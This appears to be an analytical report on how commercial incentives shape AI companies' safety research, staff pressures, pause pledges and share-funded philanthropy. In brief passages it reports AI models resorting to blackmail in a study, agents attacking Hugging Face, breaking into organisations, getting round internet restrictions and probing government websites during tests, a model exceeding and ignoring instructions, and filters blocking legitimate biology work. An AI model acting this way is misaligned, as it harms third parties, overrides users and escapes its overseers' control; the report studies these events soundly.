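Published papers give a rough picture of which problems companies choose. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also assessed what a company stood to gain from each topic.

| Topic | Papers | What a company stands to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | A lot: more helpful, less offensive models |
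| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect: helps with recruitment and perhaps with model design |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | A lot: opens up higher-stakes uses |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | A fair amount: regulators increasingly require them |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Little: restrictions may make agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | A lot, though some methods are far from ready |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little: long-term work with no early product |
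| Unlearning | 2 | Some: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms | 1 | Little: may bring bad publicity and liability |
| Safety of interacting AI systems | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Little, unless it allows wider use of such models |

Topics that are more useful to companies mostly have more papers, as we would expect if private returns influence research. Interpretability is the main exception. Most of those papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain them better than general commercial incentives. Honesty has fewer papers than its usefulness would suggest, but companies may keep that work private because it could improve their products. The people who rated the topics already knew the paper counts, so the match is weaker evidence than a prediction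 made in advance.

In 2024, Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would have little new incentive to study model organisms, interacting AI systems or safety by design, and that these topics might progress slowly without outside money. But Anthropic researchers had already pioneered work on model organisms, and the company has since supported other research that could alarm the public, such as the fellowship project in which leading models resorted to blackmail.

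Strauss and colleagues examined a much larger set of papers and included work on systems already in use. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search picked out possible safety papers, and a language model then removed the false matches and put each remaining paper into one of eight categories:

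- testing and evaluation
- alignment before release
- risks after release, including addictive or persuasive behaviour
- ethics and bias
- safety of agents and of groups of agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

Universities contributed to 795 of the safety papers and companies to 383. When Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, universities had 438 safety papers and companies had 255. By that measure, safety made up about one in six of the companies' generative AI papers and one in eight of the universities', so the companies don't neglect safety as a whole.

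Companies published safety papers mainly on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and both areas grew quickly. Universities studied ethics and bias far more than companies did. Policy, risks after release and the safety of agents remained low priorities for companies, even as they began to sell agents.

Other researchers cite the companies' work heavily. The five companies' generative AI papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In safety research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had more citations than any of the six universities. OpenAI's count leaves out the citations of its InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000.

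Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, found a similar pattern in AI research generally. They checked the acknowledgements in 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences for company funding. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with only public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no stated funder. Company-funded papers also tended to cite one another and to favour recent work.

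Citations may spread a company's choice of topics to researchers it has never paid. A student who wants readers has a reason to extend a famous OpenAI method rather than start on a problem that attracts no citations. But papers may also be cited for their quality, or because they report experiments on models that few universities could afford to train. The data end in 2022 and don't separate safety from other AI research, so they can't show how strong the effect is in safety. Acknowledgements also don't cover the salaries of a company's own staff or money that authors didn't mention.

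### Harms after release

The companies published little about what happens once people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms connected with eight high-risk areas and found matches in 4% of the companies' generative AI papers and 6% of the universities'. The two groups differ more in some individual areas. The following rates are each group's paper count in an area divided by its total output.

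| Area | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Companies wrote about invented facts and coding errors at twice the universities' rate. These faults annoy paying customers, so the private return on fixing them is high. Universities published at more than twice the companies' rate on medicine and misinformation, where more of the harm falls on people other than the customer. We would expect this pattern if companies favored research with a high private return. However, the companies' rates for misinformation and medicine are based on only eight and nine papers, respectively, so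 a handful more would change them noticeably.

University and company researchers both largely ignored persuasion, flattery and addiction. Strauss and colleagues found 16 university papers and six company papers in this area, none of them about users becoming addicted to chatbots or forming relationships with them. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with personalities, already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Only four papers in the collection covered the moderation and filtering that companies rely on to block harmful content.

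The keyword search looked for words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper on how well a chatbot diagnoses patients if the paper used neither word. It also matched many papers that weren't safety research. Only 18% of the matching finance papers were safety research, so a paper on predicting share prices could count as attention to a high-risk area. The totals could therefore overstate or understate the amount of safety research on these topics.

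Companies publish some findings about harm from AI models after release, mostly about misuse by criminals. In 2025 Anthropic reported that people had used its Claude models for recruitment fraud, malware and networks of fake social media accounts. Strauss and colleagues argue that such disclosures leave out harm from companies' own commercial decisions. A report about fraudsters makes the company look like a victim or a guardian, but a study of whether its chatbot keeps lonely users talking for too long could become evidence in a lawsuit.

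Strauss and colleagues work for a project that campaigns for more disclosure by AI companies, and their recommendations match its aims. Their counts of papers don't depend on those recommendations, but their choice of high-risk areas reflects their view of what matters. Someone who worried mainly about losing control of advanced AI would have chosen different areas and might have found the companies' focus on alignment reassuring.

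### Other explanations for the pattern

Companies may simply study the problems that only they have the models, data and computing power to study. Testing an unreleased model requires access to it, and few universities can afford to train a large model on human feedback. It would make sense for companies to do this work and leave cheaper topics to others. This could explain much of their research on alignment and evaluation, though choosing topics for private return would lead them to the same research.

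The two explanations imply different amounts of published research on harms after release. Companies have records of what millions of users ask, how the models reply and what goes wrong, while outsiders see only fragments. If companies concentrated on what only they could study, they would publish a lot about how people use their products. They publish little, which fits the private-return explanation better, although privacy is also a legitimate reason to be cautious about publishing. Interpretability fits neither explanation well. Researchers can make progress on it without the largest models, and its commercial benefits are indirect, yet Anthropic has published a lot about it.

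Beliefs about AI may also explain the focus on alignment and evaluation. Strauss and colleagues attribute it partly to the idea that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which influenced both developers and some university centres. Someone who believed this would study the model itself rather than its effects on hiring or advertising, even without a product to sell. Comparing companies could help to separate the influence of belief from that of profit. If Microsoft and Meta, which did not grow out of the AI safety movement, chose much the same safety topics as Anthropic and OpenAI, shared commercial interests would be the more likely cause. Strauss and colleagues have some of the necessary data, but their sample contains few papers from Meta.

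Cost also matters, especially in research on people. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). In every discipline, respondents valued studies with human participants more than their own current practice reflected. They named lack of time as the biggest obstacle, followed by lack of money. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Technical researchers valued human studies less than social researchers did, and some students' supervisors discouraged such work.

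About 70% of the survey's respondents were academics, so universities have their own reasons for neglecting this kind of research. An AI developer that sold nothing might well neglect it too. But large developers already have users and can afford a $300,000 study, so cost is a weaker excuse for them. Several interviewees doubted that industry research is neutral, and one said that companies have business incentives to make their models look extremely robust. People in the interviewees' field also want companies' data and expertise. Bo and colleagues interviewed only one person from industry, so their study provides little evidence of how companies see the matter.

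### Research that companies don't publish

Every count of papers misses work that companies keep private. Some secrecy protects the public, since a paper on how a model resists attacks can help attackers. Delaney and colleagues therefore think companies do more research on robustness than appears in the ten papers those companies have published on it. Companies also hold back methods that would help competitors, and some researchers never write up their results because it takes too long. Internal review can also stop staff from publishing some work.

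Unpublished research could explain part of the gap after release. Developers monitor their products and change their models in response to complaints, and a team that studies emotional dependence on a chatbot might never write a paper about it. In that case, the company's users could be safer than the publication record suggests. But other developers would learn nothing from the work, and outsiders could not check it.

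A paper count is also a poor measure of effort, because one interpretability paper may take a large team a year while another describes a few weeks of tests on existing models. Staff numbers and computing time for each safety topic would be much better evidence, and every developer could publish them without revealing how any method works. Changes in these figures over time would be even more informative. If a developer moved staff to studying emotional dependence soon after courts began to award damages for it, that would be strong evidence that private return guides its choice of problems.

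## Pressures on safety researchers inside AI companies

A safety researcher at an AI developer may not get the computing power to study an important problem, or permission to publish the results. Several researchers have blamed commercial pressure for this, sometimes to their own detriment, and their employers usually dispute it. Outsiders rarely see the budgets and messages that could settle these disputes, so most of the evidence comes from resignations, anonymous interviews and the companies' own statements.

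### Computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led it. OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 both men resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

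About six people familiar with the team backed him up, according to Kahn (2024) in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team never received anything close to 20%. Its regular budget was far smaller, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. The team published a paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but one source said the team lacked the computing power for its more ambitious ideas. A later New Yorker investigation, summarised in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, put the team's share at 1 to 2%.

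OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. That summer OpenAI told a group of US senators that it had always intended the 20% for safety work across the company and was keeping its promise. The original announcement is somewhat consistent with this reading. In it, OpenAI offered the computing power for "superintelligence alignment", called the new team its main bet and expected other teams to contribute.

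OpenAI also never told the team how it would count the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1 or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, the team's small share was on schedule, but OpenAI would have to provide the remaining 14 to 17% in the final year, which ends in July 2027.

There is good evidence that the team was short of computing power, and weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the exact terms of its promise. The reason for the shortage is even less clear. Leike blamed the company's focus on products. But the team had also lost Sutskever, who voted to fire Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after a staff revolt brought Altman back. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse from then on, because no one else on the team had enough influence to defend its budget. Another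 said the trouble had started earlier. Almost every AI researcher wants more chips, so it would help to know how often OpenAI refused similar requests from its product teams.

Many of Leike's colleagues left in the same year. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, who quit in April 2024, that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of very advanced AI remained. Kokotajlo described those who left as individually giving up. OpenAI kept hiring, and by Olson's broader count it had about 200 safety staff in March 2026. Leike himself moved to Anthropic, which also sells AI, so he evidently objected to OpenAI's priorities more than to commercial research itself.

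### Permission to publish

The best-known dispute over publication took place at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, had written a paper with colleagues and university researchers about large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they absorb from internet text and their power to mislead readers. Google managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that she would agree on a date to leave if Google didn't answer. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but Gebru says Google fired her.

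Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said that the paper ignored recent work on reducing both energy use and bias, and that its authors had submitted it a day before their deadline when reviewers needed two weeks. Colleagues answered that Google often approved papers at short notice. Dean's objection to the literature review may have been fair, but a reviewer would normally just ask for changes. Google also had a large commercial interest in language models, which makes its unusually severe response look worse but doesn't prove that this interest was the motive. The paper came out in March 2021 anyway, because two of its authors worked at the University of Washington and did not need Google's permission.

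In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had interviewed seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and required more people to approve them. One employee said the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini was less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4. Google DeepMind said it still published hundreds of papers a year.

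These two practices affect safety differently. A six-month delay to a paper on a new training method mostly protects a company's lead, and the public still learns about the method eventually. But if a company suppresses an unflattering comparison and publishes the flattering ones, readers will overrate its model. The claim about the Gemini paper is therefore more serious, but its only source is one unnamed employee.

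At OpenAI, the complaints concerned research on jobs. Wired reported in December 2025 that at least two members of the company's economic research team had left, and that several people thought OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish findings about economic harm. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied in a message to staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but also had to build solutions, because it was the one putting AI into the world. OpenAI said it had widened the team's work since hiring its first chief economist.

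OpenAI still published research on the subject. In September 2025 it released a test in which the best models, including a competitor's, produced work close in quality to that of experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. That result is worrying for the professionals, but a company that sells AI to businesses can also use it as an advertisement. A study of people who had lost their jobs would have no such use, so whether OpenAI published one would be better evidence of what it is willing to publish.

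In 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune about similar pressure on safety research. He said that people trying to publish on the risks of very advanced AI felt a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was fit to publish. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for such systems and left that October, made a milder criticism. He thought a company could reasonably limit what its staff published, and had helped write OpenAI's rules, but he had come to find the rules too restrictive.

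### Exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI could use departing employees' shares to keep them quiet. It asked them to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention the agreement itself. Kahn reports that anyone who refused would forfeit their vested equity (shares they had already earned), and that OpenAI could take back the shares of anyone who signed and then spoke out. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity made up most of his family's wealth. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he said he had given it up to remain free to criticise the company.

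After Vox published OpenAI's non-disparagement terms, Altman wrote that he had not known about them and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company dropped the terms. Vox then reported that Altman's signature was on corporate documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. This makes his claim harder to believe, though chief executives do sign documents they have not read closely. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

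A clause like OpenAI's puts far more pressure on a person than owning shares does. If someone with vested shares worth $2 million published a criticism that lowered the company's value by 0.1%, she would lose $2,000 as an ordinary shareholder but could lose the whole $2 million under the clause. OpenAI never enforced the clause, but that made little difference because former staff didn't know that it wouldn't. Some of Kahn's sources asked him not to name them for fear of losing their equity.

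### Promises to pause

Safety staff can cite a company's public commitments to oppose a manager who wants to launch too early, but only while those commitments remain in force. From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. The policy's third version dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

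Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change again in the autumn in a long reply to Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduces the reply in his newsletter thezvi, sums up Amodei's case as a need for flexibility.

Amodei may be right about the effect of stopping alone. But competition also makes a pause more harmful to the company, so a pledge that lapses when rivals are close will apply mainly when pausing would do the company little harm. Every developer in the race can make the same argument, including the least careful. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he founded Resolution, told Reuters that companies exaggerate the extent to which this is a coordination problem and could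 simply stop by themselves. In Anthropic's favour, Amodei published an essay in September asking the whole industry to slow down, as his argument would require.

OpenAI has kept its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but in May 2026 it added a narrower document. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional company, found that the new document omits the framework's commitment to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger. The new document also mostly covers models released to the public, while the framework includes models that only employees use. OpenAI wrote the new document to comply with Californian and European rules, and California can fine the company for breaking it.

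Calvin accuses Anthropic of being the first to write a weaker document of this kind. Neither case has to involve bad faith. If a law punishes a company for breaking its published promises but doesn't specify what they must contain, the company's lawyers will advise it to promise less.

### Resigning in public

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. His posts drew more than 100 million views. But he had worked on pretraining, not safety, and had been at Anthropic for only four months. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He worried that people under pressure to race would end up cutting corners. He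 also rejects the label of whistleblower, explaining in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he had only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some staff believe, but weak evidence that Anthropic mistreats its safety researchers. By resigning, he gave up Anthropic shares that would have started to vest two months later. He still owns OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if governments acted on his warning.

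Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10% and admitting that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger also thought the company was trying its best. A company that tightly controlled what its safety staff said would be unlikely to allow such statements, although a junior researcher may not feel as free to speak as a team leader.

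That autumn the non-profit Palisade Research released interviews with 12 people who work or used to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving put the chance of human extinction at roughly 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risk. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* points out that Palisade found interviewees through its own contacts, that safety staff are over-represented and that it had released only 12 of 22 recordings.

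Only one of the 12 interviewees had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left. Mowshowitz claims on his blog, thezvi, that companies discourage current staff from talking about these risks, mainly through social pressure but sometimes by refusing permission. He says this is most common at Anthropic. The interviews fit his claim, but the sample is too small, and was chosen in the wrong way, to confirm it, and Hubinger's reply is evidence against it.

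David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. His criticism concerns how the company handles safety from day to day. Mowshowitz, who quotes Robinson's essay at length in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (thezvi), notes that extinction is not Robinson's main concern. Robinson complains that OpenAI runs dangerous systems without the safety habits of an airport or a nuclear power plant, and that as far as he knows he never met a colleague with experience in such fields. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct".

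A company in a hurry might well skip the slow procedures that Robinson wants, so commercial pressure could explain part of what he saw. But he also said in an interview that the trouble with alignment is that nobody knows how to do it, not a lack of resources or effort. If so, OpenAI could have kept its promise to the Superalignment team and still have no solution.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. A press article in September had described a design in OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Security staff asked the three to unlock their phones and found that some of them had used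 disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear rules on sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns (*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*). The researchers deny leaking anything and say nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak, one of the three, had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

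Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reports that in September Balesni had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, and that Korbak had written that he was happy to be allowed to criticise his employer. Neither lost his job over these posts at the time. But a general warning about extinction reveals nothing to competitors, whereas a discussion of Astra's design might. OpenAI could tolerate such warnings and still punish researchers for discussing a design, and safety researchers can't do much about a risky design without discussing it.

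The disappearing messages are not conclusive evidence, because people use that setting both to hide leaks and as an ordinary precaution. OpenAI later spoke of a "pattern of misconduct" but gave no details. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that Balesni said part of him hoped it had only been a badly run investigation by tired people.

The dismissals could frighten other staff even if OpenAI had good grounds, because colleagues can't avoid an offence that nobody has described to them. Wang worries that employees will now be afraid to tell outside evaluators what is going on. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the affair as an excuse to pull back from METR. It has not done so. Some weeks later it signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In the same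 week California sued OpenAI, alleging a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. If the case goes to trial, the state may obtain internal records that reporters could not get.

### Pauses and cancelled releases

Both companies have also given up time and sales for safety. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's board committee on safety and security, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model and had met no resistance. He also said its requests for more information had caused further delays. Not For Private Gain, generally a harsh critic, calls this encouraging but complains that nobody outside the company knows which models Kolter meant or why the committee acted.

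Larger interruptions followed in the summer of 2026. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September OpenAI suspended further training and testing of its most capable models and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

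| Decision | Known cost | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI committee asks for two delays (dates unknown) | Not disclosed | The committee's own review |
| Anthropic withholds its Mythos models from general sale, February to June 2026 | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Concern about the models' hacking ability |
| OpenAI pauses training, August 2026 | Two weeks for some models, longer for the largest run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might be a critical cyber risk |
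| Anthropic halts some evaluations and training, August 2026 | Several weeks | Its models' break-ins at three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | Not disclosed | An agent that got round internet restrictions, and others that had probed government websites |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | An important launch | Internal tests in which the model exceeded its instructions |

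Neither company has said how much these decisions cost. The August pause seems to have cost OpenAI fairly little, since it could keep selling its existing models and began releasing Astra six days after restarting the large run. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had never updated the Preparedness Framework to specify safeguards for a model as dangerous as Astra, and improvised them instead.

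Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more, but the company also had a commercial reason to do it. AFP reports that OpenAI considered the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Customers would have disliked this as much as safety researchers did. OpenAI launched a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the same week. A company gains a lot by holding back a model that disobeys its users, so we can infer little from this decision about what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

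Mythos comes closer to that case. Amodei says Anthropic could have sold the models widely from February but, until it had stronger safeguards in June, offered them only to selected partners, who used them to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. He also says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so much legitimate work that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer rules. He has a strong incentive to stress such sacrifices, but customers can check the claim about the filters. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees that its choices were costly but notes that other considerations forced several of them.

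Incidents and outside exposure explain the August pauses better than the influence of safety staff does. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI discovered that its models had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police, and the long pause followed. This sequence doesn't prove that anyone put the schedule first, because the responders may have misjudged signs that are much easier to read in hindsight.

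Staff had more visible influence in September. The New York Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday* describes how, after Coxon resigned, employees at several companies urged their executives to pause. Altman told an OpenAI meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to list their shares, and feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies give way to internal criticism partly because they fear losing people they can't easily replace.

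His argument is plausible for a field with so few experienced researchers, but it is hard to test on these events because the internal appeals, the new incidents and politicians' attention all came within a few weeks. The tests that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra are the best sign that safety work inside a company can affect a launch, because they happened before the public had seen the model.

### Why the record is hard to read

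Kolter's two delays became public only because he had to testify in a lawsuit. A researcher who resigns in protest may reach millions of people in a day, while one who persuades her manager to postpone a launch has no reason to announce it and may not be allowed to. Suppose that safety staff and managers have 100 serious disputes in a year and the staff win 80 of them. If the press heard about one in 40 of the wins and one in four of the losses, it would report two wins and five losses, and readers would conclude that the staff usually lose.

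The people who speak also have their own interests. Someone who leaves for a rival developer or starts a new organisation benefits if her old employer looks careless, and someone who stays has a salary and shares to protect. Their testimony is most useful when it goes against those interests, as Achiam's did when he accepted Robinson's criticism of the company they had both worked for.

Company secrecy hides safety researchers' failures as well as their successes. Researchers may stop asking for computing power they don't expect to get, or never write a paper they expect a reviewer to block, and outsiders see no record of either. Former employees may also have signed contracts like OpenAI's, which forbade them to acknowledge that the terms existed. For years, nobody outside could tell whether a former employee was content or had agreed to keep quiet.

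## Philanthropy paid for with AI company shares

An AI developer's share price also matters to people who have never worked there, including some of the donors who pay for safety research. The largest current charitable pledges from people in the AI industry consist of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Equity exposure, the degree to which a funder's wealth rises and falls with a company's share price, creates a conflict of interest when the funder also chooses grants that could help or hurt that company.

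### Who holds what

The OpenAI Foundation has the largest holding. When OpenAI became a more conventional company in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, and its board kept control of the business. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), quoting The New York Times, reports figures from the foundation's first tax filing since then. The foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. It had started that year with about $14 million.

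Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each had about 240 million shares before the listing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the pledge is worth roughly $112 billion at the listing price. In February, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge is not legally enforceable, and Canelakes (2026) stresses in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the founders can withdraw it and that its value depends on the share price.

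In October, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders' approval. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half. The fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns, may not use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

Anthropic also matches shares that its employees give to charity. It gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff, and one for each donated by newer staff. The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* reports that about half of employees take part. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion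 and that the match could add $53 billion. The $156 billion in the title includes the employees' pledges, the match and the Public Benefit Fund, but apparently not the founders' $112 billion.

Several long-standing funders of AI safety were early investors in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who set up giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, and Eric Schmidt of Schmidt Sciences also took part. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have since moved their stake to a non-profit. It is unclear how many shares Tallinn still owns.

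| Holding | Value | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation: about 26% of OpenAI, plus rights to more shares | $167 billion (end of 2025) | Already belongs to the foundation |
| Anthropic founders: 80% of their equity | $112 billion (November 2026 listing price) | Voluntary pledge that they can revoke |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund: 5% of Anthropic | About $71 billion (listing price) | Belongs to a company that Anthropic owns |
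| Anthropic's match for employee gifts: over 550 million shares | About $46 billion (listing price) | Reserved, but depends on employees giving their own shares |
| Moskovitz and Tuna: up to 0.8% of Anthropic | Up to $12 billion (listing price) | Reportedly given to a non-profit in 2025 |
| Tallinn: early investment in Anthropic | Unknown | Private investment |

Charities can spend little of this money today. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must set the number, price and date of each sale well in advance, often by 60 days. Many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. The share price could also be very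 different by then. TechCrunch's estimate was based on about $95 a share, but Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports that the shares fell below $83 within days of the listing.

### Where Moskovitz and Tuna's shares went

Published accounts agree that Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal stake in Anthropic but differ on who received it. Forbes reported that the couple moved the shares into an unnamed non-profit vehicle in early 2025. A spokesperson told The New York Times that the recipient was an undisclosed non-profit and that the couple wanted to avoid profiting personally. Moskovitz has said that the shares are "entirely in our foundation". Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient.

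Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* compares these statements with the latest available tax filing from the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. The filing lists $10.1 billion in assets and names hundreds of public companies, but it groups private investments under general headings, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic is among them. The statements may also be compatible, because "our foundation" could mean Good Ventures or be Moskovitz's informal name for another non-profit that he and Tuna control.

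Who owns the shares affects how closely Coefficient's budget depends on Anthropic. If Good Ventures owns them, a rise in their price gives Coefficient's largest donor more to spend. If a separate organisation with other purposes owns them, the link is weaker. The couple could settle the question by naming the owner.

The size of the stake is just as uncertain. In November 2025 Forbes estimated that it was worth $500 million, which would be 0.13% of Anthropic at the $380 billion valuation of February 2026. A 0.13% stake would be worth about $2 billion at the listing price if the company had issued no new shares. Forbes later put the stake at up to 0.8%, or $12 billion, though the true figure could be much lower. Growth in Anthropic's value can't explain the whole difference, so Forbes must have changed its estimate of how many shares the couple had.

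### Exposure, decisions and the share price

A funder's shares in an AI company are most likely to affect its grants when the shares make up much of the funder's wealth, someone with an interest in the company chooses the grants, and a grantee's work could move the share price. Critics often treat evidence of one of these conditions as evidence of the others.

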